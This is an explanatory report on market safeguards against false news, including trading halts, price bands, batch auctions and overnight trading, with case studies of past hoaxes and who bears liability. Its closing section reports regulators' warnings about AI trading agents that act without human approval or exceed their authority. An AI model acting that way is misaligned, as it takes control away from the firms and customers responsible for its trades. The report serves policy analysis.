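Traders can cancel their orders during a halt, but NYSE doesn't automatically cancel waiting market orders in the shares it lists. If a false report leads a program to send a sell order just before the halt, that order will trade in the reopening auction unless somebody cancels it. S&P 500 futures reopen ten minutes after the halt begins, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Shares reopen at least five minutes later, so futures prices give the first sign of whether traders still believe the report.

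Price bands for single shares, by contrast, move with the price. Under the limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan, the band surrounds the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. A large company's share with an average of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading continues normally if buyers take those offers or sellers cancel them in that time. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can add another five.

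Most limit states never become pauses. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, a ratio of 11 percent. In the other cases, blocking trades outside the band for a few seconds was enough to avoid a pause.

Futures exchanges also have faster tools. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes "velocity logic", which suspends a futures market when its price moves too far within a very short time, and "price banding", which rejects orders too far from the last price. During the US trading day, S&P 500 futures also have daily limits at falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent. When futures reach a limit, traders can keep trading at or above the limit price unless the share market also halts.

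A news halt is the only one of these safeguards that depends on what has been reported. Nasdaq uses one code when it halts a share because important news is pending and another when the news is out but investors need time to absorb it, according to StoneX's *Trading halts*. US exchanges generally expect listed companies to warn them at least ten minutes before releasing important news during trading hours. If a suspicious press release appears without that warning, exchange staff can quickly halt the share and call the company. This check wouldn't help with reports of an explosion or a change in tariffs, because listed companies don't issue them.

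### Would the rules have stopped past hoaxes?

The Associated Press hoax of 2013 did not trigger a market-wide trading halt. The S&P 500 fell by 0.93 percent, and the first halt required a fall of 7 percent.

The SEC had scheduled new price bands to start on 8 April 2013, two weeks before the hoax, for the largest companies and some funds. SPY, the big S&P 500 fund, fell by about 1 percent, well within a 5 percent band, but a few individual shares may have fallen much further. According to Daily Maverick, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher said soon after the hoax that it would be "interesting to see what, if any, circuit breakers were triggered". The SEC does not appear to have published an answer.

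It is also unclear whether trading in S&P 500 futures paused. In 2010 the Chicago exchange's system paused trading in them if a cascade of stop-loss orders would have moved the price by more than six index points. The index fell by 14.6 points in 2013, but over two minutes, so there may have been no single cascade of more than six points. The main accounts of that day don't mention a pause, but one that lasted only five seconds, as in 2010, would have been easy to miss.

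At its low on the morning of 7 April 2025, the S&P 500 was 4.7 percent below the previous Friday's close, and would have had to fall another 2.4 percent to trigger a halt. The surge that followed could not trigger one, because market-wide halts apply only to falls. It also made a halt less likely on the way back down, because at its peak the index was 3.4 percent above Friday's close and would have had to fall 10 percent to trigger one. A false rally can therefore be followed by a large fall without a market-wide halt.

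A price band covers rises as well as falls, but a price can move steadily without triggering it. If trading is even, the average over the last five minutes of a steady move is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago. A large company's share therefore has to move by about 2 percent a minute to get 5 percent away from its average. Even if the whole 8.5 percent rise from the morning's low had happened in the ten minutes after 10:08, a share that steadily followed the index would have been only about 2 percent above its average. Delays in updating the average could have added another one or two percentage points, still short of 5 percent. Shares that jumped suddenly or rose much faster than the index could have hit their bands.

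No published US figures show how many shares paused on 7 April 2025. Large companies' shares averaged about 0.4 pauses a day in total that year, but the LULD Operating Committee's report doesn't give totals for individual days. In *The Trump Effect*, the data company BMLL counted more than 80,000 volatility halts worldwide on 7 April. That is over seven times the US total for the whole year, so unless BMLL counts halts very differently, at least 85 percent of them were in other countries.

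*Trading halts in focus as tariff tensions spark market swings* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that Japanese stock index futures paused that day during heavy selling in Asia, before the false headline appeared. Most Asian markets have circuit breakers for both rises and falls, while the daily limits on S&P 500 futures cover only falls during New York trading hours. Velocity logic could have suspended the S&P 500 futures during the surge, but no suspension appears in the published timelines.

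The forged Vinci release of 2016 is a better example of what a pause can do. Vinci's shares fell 18 percent in eight minutes, or about 2.3 percent a minute. If the fall had been steady, a US-style 5 percent band would have stopped trading after about three minutes, with the shares down roughly 7 percent. The pause would have lasted from about 16:09 to 16:14, and Vinci's spokesman denied the release at 16:10. Heavy trading after the headlines would have delayed the pause somewhat by pulling the average towards the newest prices. Trading did not actually stop until 16:15, five minutes after the denial.

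A five-minute pause is therefore useful against a forgery that a company can quickly disown. It is too short for a claim like the false tariff headline, which the White House took 22 minutes to deny. Even a 15-minute market-wide halt that began with the headline would have ended before the denial.

### Oil and cryptocurrency

CME pauses trading in oil futures when the price moves 10 percent in either direction within an hour, but the pause lasts only two minutes. West Texas Intermediate fell by as much as 19 percent on 10 March 2026, when the US energy secretary's account falsely claimed that the navy had escorted a tanker. The published prices don't show whether it fell fast enough to trigger the pause. A pause might have given traders time to see that the post had been deleted, but the White House didn't deny the claim until the afternoon.

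Cryptocurrencies trade day and night on many separate exchanges, with no common halt. If one exchange stops trading, customers can go elsewhere, and the price continues to move there. CME's cryptocurrency futures do pause after a 10 percent move within an hour, but the false post from the SEC's account in 2024 would not have triggered a pause, because it moved bitcoin up by 2.7 percent and then down by almost 6 percent. The false Walmart announcement pushed Litecoin up by 34 percent, but a pause in futures would not have stopped people buying the currency itself. No main exchange had the authority to call a news halt for Litecoin as a whole, and a halt in Walmart's shares would have protected Walmart investors rather than Litecoin buyers.

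### Do halts calm markets?

A trading pause gives new buyers time to arrive when those already in the market can't or won't buy more. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known example. A mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the combined holdings of high-frequency traders and market makers never exceeded 6,000 contracts over four days that included the crash. These traders could hold the fund's contracts only briefly before selling them on.

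By 2:45:28 p.m. the futures order book had bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange's computer then halted trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction set the price at which trading resumed. The futures price stabilised and soon began to recover.

This timing suggests that the pause helped, but one case can't show that it caused the recovery. The price had already fallen far enough to attract buyers and might have turned anyway. The pause also didn't protect the shares themselves. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. Regulators introduced price bands on single shares partly to prevent such trades.

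The exchanges that run the LULD Plan believe that its price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. They have an interest in saying so, and a rule that forbids extreme trades is almost guaranteed to reduce them. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, used Nasdaq order books to look for effects on the rest of trading. They found that pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but that prices were more volatile and bid-ask spreads wider afterwards.

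When a hoax moves a stock, getting the price right matters more than reducing volatility. If the denial arrives during a trading pause, the price should jump when trading resumes, and that jump would make the pause look harmful in a study that measured only volatility. Most pauses follow genuine news or ordinary trading in small companies, so their average effect is weak evidence of how well they work against a hoax.

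Evidence on market-wide halts comes mainly from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell far enough to reach the 7 percent trigger on four days as the pandemic spread. It never reached the next trigger, at 13 percent. The exchanges' own review concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But nobody can observe what prices would have done without the halts, and the market was reacting to real bad news rather than false reports.

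### The rush to sell before a halt

The prospect of a halt may also cause the fall that the halt is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect the next drop to stop them from selling have a reason to sell now, which pushes the price closer to the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*.

A small calculation shows when the effect should be strong. Let *q* be the chance that a halt begins before a trader has finished selling, *h* the cost of being stuck in the halt, and *c* the extra cost of selling in a hurry. Selling early pays if

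*q* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose selling in a hurry costs a trader 0.5 percent and being stuck overnight in a halt costs 3 percent. If the chance of a halt is 10 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 percent, so the trader waits. If the price drops and the chance rises to 40 percent, the expected cost of waiting rises to 1.2 percent, so the trader sells. Each such sale raises *q*, the chance of a halt, for everyone else. But if the halt lasts five minutes and being stuck costs only 0.5 percent, the trader has no reason to hurry, however likely the halt is.

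By this reasoning, China's market-wide circuit breaker of January 2016 had almost the worst design. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further drop of about two percentage points would lock investors in until the next morning. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell from the first trigger to the second within about seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January, the same fall took about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

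The rush after each reopening fits the magnet effect well, but investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was falling, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. Shanghai shares also fell about 5 percent on 11 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. The rule probably sped up the two collapses, but it can't explain the whole fall in prices that month.

US market-wide rules give traders less reason to hurry. After a 7 percent fall halts trading, the market must fall another six percentage points to trigger the next halt, which also lasts 15 minutes rather than the rest of the day.

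Studies of single shares also suggest that the design of price limits matters. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that prices in Taiwan, where limits applied for the whole day, accelerated as they approached the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such acceleration in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. The two markets differed in other ways, but the results fit the calculation above.

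The magnet effect is therefore a weak objection to five-minute pauses but a serious one to long closures whose triggers are close together. It hardly applies to the hoaxes of 2013 and 2025, because neither brought the US market close enough to a market-wide trigger for traders to fear being locked in.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

Some economists would change how exchanges handle trading throughout the day, rather than intervene only when prices move too far. Baldauf and Mollner took their model of news and quotes almost unchanged from Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who used it to argue against continuous trading. When a quote becomes outdated, the firm that posted it races to cancel it while others race to trade against it. An exchange that handles orders one at a time rewards only the firm whose order arrives first, even by a millionth of a second, so firms spend heavily on speed.

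Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, held perhaps every tenth of a second. The exchange collects orders during each interval, treats them as simultaneous, and trades them all at the single price that best balances supply and demand.

Suppose a market maker bids $50.05 for a share and news then cuts the share's value to $49.95. In continuous trading, the fastest seller gets $50.05. In a batch auction, the market maker has until the end of the interval to cancel the bid. If the bid is still there, several fast traders may want to sell to the market maker, and each has a reason to undercut the others. This pushes the auction price towards $49.95, so the market maker loses little.

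The saving can be large. If a slow market maker receives news one millisecond after the fastest traders, those traders have an advantage only when the news arrives in the last millisecond of the interval. With intervals of 100 milliseconds, that is 1 percent of the time. In the earlier example with ten investors and five ten-cent jumps a minute, the break-even spread was 6.7 cents. If only 1 percent of the jumps caused losses, the spread would fall to about 0.1 cents, well below the usual minimum of one cent.

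Speed bumps are a simpler way to reduce the advantage of speed. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). This gives it time to update certain waiting orders whose prices follow the wider market, so that fast traders can't trade against them at an old price. Some other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that trade against existing quotes, which would give market makers more time to cancel those quotes.

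Neither design can do much to limit trading on a hoax that people still believe minutes later. The first denial of the Associated Press tweet came after 132 seconds, which is about 377,000 times as long as IEX's delay. An exchange running ten auctions a second would have held 1,320 in that time, and traders who believed the tweet could have sold in every one. Even a news-reading program that takes 300 milliseconds to score an article would miss only about three auctions.

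Batch auctions could still make the first fall in price smaller. Market makers who don't fear losing a race by a microsecond may leave more bids in place, and each sale then moves the price less. But a market maker who thinks there is a fair chance that the president has been injured will want to cancel its bids anyway, and an auction gives it plenty of time to do so. A speed bump that favours market makers could even make the first fall worse, because it lets them cancel their bids before anyone can sell to them.

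An exchange could delay every order long enough for a newsroom or spokesman to respond to a false report, but ordinary trades would then have to wait for minutes too. A pause that begins only after an unusual price move disrupts much less trading. Very short delays and trading halts therefore solve different problems, and an exchange that adopts such delays still needs halts.

### Trading through the night

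Five US stock exchanges started overnight trading on 6 December 2026, according to *23/5 Trading Goes Live as Exchanges Compete for Overnight Liquidity* (Lyudvig, 2026). The overnight session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., and trading then continues until 8 p.m., when the exchanges close for an hour of maintenance. They still close at weekends. The change is mostly for investors overseas, though CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Discusses SEC Approval of Nasdaq Proposal to Expand Trading Hours* says exchanges also want to compete with digital-asset platforms that never close.

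Few people trade at night so far. Overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up 0.8 percent of US share volume between April and June 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Hourly volume was therefore less than a hundredth of the daytime rate. With so few orders waiting, a modest sale after a false report could use up every bid near the current price.

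The safeguards are also looser at night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out temporary price bands based on two prices, the official close and the last ordinary-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lesser of the two, and the upper limit 20 percent above the greater. If a share closes at $100 and trades at $104 in the evening, it can then trade anywhere between $80 and $124.80 all night. (Cheap shares have wider bands, and funds that multiply an index's moves have bands several times as wide.)

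These bands stay fixed overnight, so a gradual fall in the share price can't move them down as it can during the day. But the overnight limit for a large company's share is four times the daytime one, so a false report can push the price down by almost 20 percent without reaching it. Reaching the limit doesn't automatically pause trading. Exchanges only have to block trades and quotes outside the band, and the share can continue to trade inside it.

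A share's main exchange may halt trading in it if staff think orderly trading requires this, for example because traders keep placing orders outside the band. The halt then lasts until the overnight session ends at 4 a.m. If staff halted a share at 10 p.m., its company would have six hours to find and deny a false report, far longer than any daytime pause allows. If the report were true, holders would be unable to sell for those six hours. The SEC's reason for the wait is that more people will be ready to trade after the overnight session.

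Somebody has to decide to use this safeguard, at an hour when few people are working. A company's press office may also take much longer to answer at 2 a.m. than Vinci's did on a Tuesday afternoon. But most investors can ignore an overnight price and wait until morning. Those most at risk are people with stop-loss orders that remain active overnight and owners of trading programs that run unattended.

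Market-wide halts at 7 and 13 percent don't operate overnight. S&P 500 futures do pause for two minutes after a 3.5 percent move within an hour, and can't move more than 7 percent either way. A fund that tracks the same index could keep trading during that pause, because its own price band has no automatic halt. Sellers could then switch from the futures to the fund, where there may be even fewer buyers.

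Shares have the least protection from 4:00 to 9:30 a.m. and from 4 to 8 p.m., when neither the overnight nor the daytime bands apply. The exchanges ended the overnight bands at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results before the main session, and bands based on the previous day's prices could stop shares from responding to those results. But Kevin Hassett's 2025 interview about tariffs took place at about 8:30 a.m., and if the false headline had appeared then, no price band would have applied to any US share. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* reports a poll of members of the trading industry in which three-quarters of respondents wanted bands during all trading hours.

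Closing at night used to give everyone time to check late news. Nasdaq noted that firms also used the closure to process share splits, mergers and other changes. With only an hour's break left, it proposed to halt affected shares from before 9 p.m. until 8 a.m. the next day, as the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) explains. Nasdaq can schedule these halts in advance because the events are planned. If an unexpected report appears at midnight, an exchange has to decide on the spot whether to halt trading.

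The overnight bands are a first version. The exchanges plan to include overnight trading in their quarterly reports and use the results to propose permanent rules. If they also recorded the news behind each large overnight move, and how long any false report took to correct, they could base the length of a halt on evidence instead of copying the 20 percent bands that private venues already used.

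## Correcting the record, cancelling trades and assigning liability

A trading halt gives people a few minutes to find out that a report is false. How long the price stays wrong and who loses money then depend largely on how quickly they correct the report and which trades they can cancel.

### The first hour

Traders first need a denial from somebody they already recognise, through a channel the attacker doesn't control. In 2013 the denial came from an Associated Press reporter's personal account, and in 2024 from the SEC chair's account. A denial should reject every part of the false claim, because a partial one leaves traders guessing about the rest.

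Outlets and accounts that repeated the claim then have to withdraw it. Deleting a post doesn't reach people who have already read it, and staff sometimes delete true posts too. A visible correction in the same place is much clearer than a deletion.

Machine-readable feeds need a separate correction that includes the original item's reference number and a field marking the item as withdrawn, so that programs can discard its score. An ordinary headline could make things worse, because software might score "Airline denies bankruptcy" as more bad news about the airline.

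Firms have little time to ask for a review of their trades. IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, for example, generally requires a request within 30 minutes of the trade. Investigators need copies of posts before anyone deletes them, and trading firms need to save the records that link each order to a news item. The French regulator opened its investigation the day after the Vinci hoax, but the court case lasted until 2024.

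### An old story about United Airlines

On 8 September 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines fell by as much as 76 percent because people mistook a six-year-old article for news. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) used the case to measure how long a false report can affect a share price.

The article was genuine. The Chicago Tribune had published it in December 2002, when the company filed for bankruptcy. On Sunday 7 September 2008 it apparently appeared among the most-viewed business stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner as the Tribune. A Google News program found the article, which seems to have had no date on it, and added it to Google's search results. The next morning, an employee of a financial information company found it while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary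 to Bloomberg's service.

| New York time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---:|
| Friday's close | | $12.30 |
| 10:53 | The employee sends the summary | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The shares start to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The shares reach their low | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg terminals | |
| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
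| 11:29 | Bloomberg posts a correction | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

These times are approximate, and the Los Angeles Times' *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008) reports that Bloomberg corrected its headline after only four minutes. Either way, the shares reached their low before the headline appeared. They had regained more than half the loss by the time Nasdaq halted trading, so some buyers must have doubted the story or thought the price too low even for a bankrupt airline.

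The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, a sign that it was old, since the shares were trading at around $12. NPR's David Schaper reported that the research firm insisted Google had dated the story 8 September 2008, while a Tribune spokesman said the story's content clearly related to 2002.

### How long the shares stayed low

United's shares closed 11.2 percent below Friday's close, but they had already lost 3.7 percent before the employee sent the summary. Measured from that point, the fall was 7.8 percent. Over several days, the price before the story becomes a poor benchmark, because oil prices and the wider market also move. Carvalho and colleagues therefore estimated where the shares would have traded without the story, using

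United's return = *c* + β₁ × (US market) + β₂ × (airline shares) + β₃ × (oil) + error,

with each return measured above the interest rate. They fitted this to six months of 15-minute prices ending on the Friday before the event. If the other two factors didn't change, a 1 percent rise in the US market went with a rise of about 1.9 percent in United's shares. The model explained about 40 percent of the variation in United's returns. They then put in the actual figures for the market, airlines and oil from 8 September onwards.

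For the rest of that week, United's shares averaged 19 percent below the estimate, and at times were 25 percent below it. They returned to the estimated level on 16 September, the seventh trading day counting the day of the event.

A gap of that size is less unusual than it sounds. The model's typical error was 1.3 percent in each 15-minute interval, and such errors add up with the square root of time. There are 26 intervals in a trading day, so after three days the typical error was

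1.3 × √78 ≈ 11.5 percent,

and after five days about 15 percent. The shares were more than two typical errors below the estimate until the end of the third day, which is fairly strong evidence that something unusual was holding them down. By Friday the gap was only slightly more than one typical error, and ordinary news about United could have produced it.

United's shares then returned to the estimate and stayed within an average of 0.3 percent of it until 24 September. This is better evidence of a temporary effect, because random errors in such a model do not tend to cancel out.

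Other US airlines followed a similar pattern. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways fell 26 to 32 percent at their lows, closed 2.5 to 5.3 percent down and also took about a week to recover. The false story may have made investors worry about the whole industry. But bad news specific to US airlines could also have kept all five airlines' shares low, and an index of airlines worldwide would reflect only part of that effect.

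### Why the 2013 recovery was faster

After the Associated Press hoax, the S&P 500 recovered within three minutes. Carvalho and colleagues tested three explanations for United's much slower recovery and found little support for any of them:

- Trading might have become more expensive. But after the first day, the closing gap between bid and offer was never more than three cents, and trading volume tended to be higher than expected.
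- Investors might have lost trust in news about United and demanded a lower price to compensate. That should have made the shares unusually volatile on the following days, but they were not.
- United had financial links to the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers was a week from collapse. Adding bank shares to the model made almost no difference.

All three tests assume that the denial completely cancelled the false report, but it may not have. United had left bankruptcy protection only in early 2006, so a story about a new bankruptcy drew attention to a real danger. An investor who knew that the article was old could still have been alarmed by how readily others believed it. The 2013 hoax left no such doubt, because people had no reason to think about the president's health again once they knew he was unhurt.

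Buying United's shares also meant taking a large risk on one weak company during a financial crisis, whereas a fund that tracks 500 companies is a much safer purchase after a sudden fall. Heavy trading and a narrow spread show that the shares were easy to buy and sell, but not that many people wanted to hold them for a week.

The two recoveries are also hard to compare because the whole market moves so much on an ordinary day that nobody could have detected a permanent loss of 0.05 percent in 2013.

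Other hoaxes about single companies fit the United pattern, at least until the end of the day. Shares in the network equipment maker PairGain rose more than 30 percent on a fake takeover story in 1999 and still closed 10.3 percent up after the story was exposed. On the day of the 2016 Vinci hoax, the company's shares closed 3.78 percent down, according to the Paris Court of Appeal, whose figure is slightly lower than the regulator's.

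Closing prices can be misleading, however. Emulex, the technology company hit by a fake press release in 2000, closed 6.5 percent down. But CNNfn (2000) reported that its shares jumped to $130 when trading resumed, about 15 percent above the previous day's close. The shares had therefore recovered completely before falling again, perhaps for other reasons.

### When an exchange cancels trades

Nasdaq reviewed all trades in United's shares between 10:55 and 11:08 and let them stand, with no right of appeal, so investors who sold during the fall did not get their shares back. ABC7 New York mentioned only one reversal, of a single trade at one cent on another exchange. Anyone who sold 1,000 shares at $3 and bought them back at $11.25 lost $8,250.

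US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade. IEX defines this as a trade with an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security, which would include typing 10,000 shares instead of 100. Someone who sells because of a false headline gets the terms they asked for and is mistaken only about the news.

During normal hours, the rules now leave little room for a review of any kind. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades made away from exchanges, allows one only in a few situations:

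- The share has no price bands, or the bands were unavailable.
- A technical fault let a trade through outside the bands.
- The trade took place after the share's main exchange had halted it.
- The reference price was wrong, for example after a share split.

The exchanges' rules are similar. According to a proposal published by the SEC (2022), price bands already give similar protection. The bands would have paused trading in United's shares long before the price fell to $3, but a trade inside the bands stands even if the news behind it was false.

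Outside normal hours, the test is how far the price was from a reference price, normally the last trade before those under review. The threshold is 20 percent for shares up to $25, 10 percent up to $50 and 6 percent above that. After a false report, a price can easily fall a long way in steps smaller than the threshold. Twenty-seven trades, each 5 percent below the one before, would take a share from $11.85 to less than $3, but none would reach the threshold if staff compared each trade only with the previous one. The rule therefore lets staff choose another reference price when there is important news, and consider the news itself.

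One exception covers some false information. FINRA and the exchanges can cancel trades made over several days if all of them were based on the same "fundamentally incorrect or grossly misinterpreted issuance information". This might include a mistake about the terms of a new share issue, but probably not an invented bankruptcy or explosion.

The case for letting trades stand is strongest for buyers. Suppose a trader doubted the United story, bought at $3 and sold at $8 before the halt. If Nasdaq had cancelled only the purchase, the trader would have sold shares they didn't own and would have had to replace them at about $11.25, turning a profit of $5 a share into a loss of $3.25. Cancelling every trade would avoid that loss, but it would still take away the profit of the people whose buying limited the fall, giving them less reason to buy next time. An older policy in CME's *Globex Trade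 Cancellations and Price Adjustments* partly accounts for this by weighing the harm from bad prices against traders' "legitimate expectations" that completed trades will stand.

The rule is harsh on sellers who believed a convincing forgery, because they bear the loss and the forger may be impossible to find. They can get compensation only from someone who was at fault, and they usually have to go to court for it.

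### Liability of forgers, hijackers and platforms

The person who creates a fake is the easiest to hold liable, if investigators can find them. In one US case, five people invented rumours about listed companies, mostly about mergers and takeovers, and traded on them. According to the Justice Department's *Five Defendants Sentenced in Options Trading Scheme*, they mainly bought short-term call options, which rise in value when a share price rises. The SEC (2023) alleged that one of the five, Milan Patel, passed the rumours to contacts at financial news services, chat rooms and message boards. Another hosted a trading webcast and shared the rumours with subscribers.

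A judge sentenced Patel to 18 months in prison. In the SEC's *Milan V. Patel*, the court also ordered him to hand over $1,125,263 in profit and about $395,000 in interest. The profit came to at most about $11,000 for each of the more than 100 rumours between December 2017 and January 2020. Most of the incidents compared earlier were far more conspicuous, but a small, repeated fraud may do as much damage without any single price move attracting attention. Investigators have to compare many trades to find it.

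Prosecutors can convict an account hijacker without proving market manipulation. Eric Council Jr. admitted to conspiracy in the takeover of the SEC's account, which was a crime regardless of how far bitcoin moved or who profited.

Platforms have much more protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has long shielded them from most claims about what their users post. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform that hosts illegal content, but only if it acts quickly once it knows about it. Neither law requires a platform to compensate a trader simply because a hoax appeared there.

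When several organisations each make a small mistake, it is hard to say who caused the loss. In 2008 a newspaper's website displayed an old article about United Airlines, Google's software indexed it, a researcher misread it and Bloomberg carried it. The ABA Journal's *Will Misdated Report About United Airlines Bring Legal Consequences?* (2008) quoted a prediction that investors who had sold their shares would soon sue. Each defendant could have argued that someone later in the chain, including the investor, should have checked the date.

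### The penalty on Bloomberg

The forged Vinci release led to the clearest test of whether a news outlet is liable for repeating a fake in good faith. In December 2019 the French regulator, the AMF, fined Bloomberg €5 million. The Paris Court of Appeal cut this to €3 million in September 2021, and France's highest court upheld the reduced fine in February 2024.

EU law counts spreading false information as market manipulation if it is likely to distort a price and the person responsible knew, or should have known, that it was false. Journalists get special treatment under Article 21 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which requires regulators to take account of press freedom and the profession's own rules. Bloomberg argued that this protected any journalist who neither profited nor meant to mislead the market. *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* sets out the court's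 different reading:

| The journalist's conduct | Can the regulator impose a penalty? |
|---|---|
| Followed professional rules, without profit or intent to mislead | No |
| Broke professional rules, without profit or intent to mislead | Yes, if press-freedom law allows it |
| Profited or meant to mislead | Yes, without the special protection |

Bloomberg fell into the middle row. The courts found several warning signs in the release, including its sensational tone and legal phrases typical of English, although Vinci was known to write to Bloomberg only in French. The release also mentioned rumours of insolvency, less than a month after Vinci had published evidence of good financial health. A check of Vinci's website would have shown that the release wasn't there.

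Investors who sold after Bloomberg's headlines lost €6.5 million, more than twice the final fine, and the fine did not repay them. Bloomberg deleted its headlines and published five corrections in less than two and a half minutes, according to the AMF's *Décision de la Commission des sanctions du 11 décembre 2019* (2020). This quick response saved Bloomberg money, because the appeal court ruled that the AMF should have taken it into account when it set the fine.

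Press groups objected. *Bloomberg v. AMF*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, argues that Article 21 exists to protect journalists and the AMF was imposing its own editorial standards on them. Bloomberg added that its journalists were victims of a sophisticated fraud and that a penalty of millions of euros would discourage honest reporting. The court replied that the law required a penalty large enough to deter careless publication. The legal maximum was €100 million, and Bloomberg had not claimed that the penalty threatened its journalism.

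The objection has some force, because a newsroom that fears a fine may delay true news as well as false. In this case, though, the check would have taken about two minutes. It is more worrying that the courts relied partly on Bloomberg's own handbook, which told journalists to verify that a release was authentic, because a regulator can use strict written rules against an outlet more easily than vague ones. The courts also cited general codes of journalism, which reduces this problem because those codes apply to everyone.

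### Firms and AI agents that trade on a fake

A firm whose program sells because of a false report normally bears its own loss. Trading on the report isn't in itself market manipulation, and the exchange won't cancel the trade. The firm may still be in trouble with its regulator if its order limits were inadequate, or with its clients if it promised checks that it didn't make. But a program that also reposts the false claim is spreading it, and under EU law its owner could be asked, as Bloomberg was, whether they should have known the claim was false.

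Regulators' recent statements about AI agents mostly concern control and record-keeping. FINRA's oversight report for 2026, published in December 2025, warned brokers about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or reach decisions that are hard to trace. The report, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's reminder to its members and ESMA's guidance on human approval all leave firms responsible for what their programs do, so a firm can't expect to escape its duties by saying that the model made the decision.

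These statements don't settle who pays when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account and the agent sells everything after reading a fake. The broker carried out a valid order, and the agent's developer may have disclaimed responsibility in its terms of use. The customer would probably bear the loss unless the broker or developer had broken a specific duty or promise. To prove that, the customer would need a record of what the agent read and why it traded, and may not have one.
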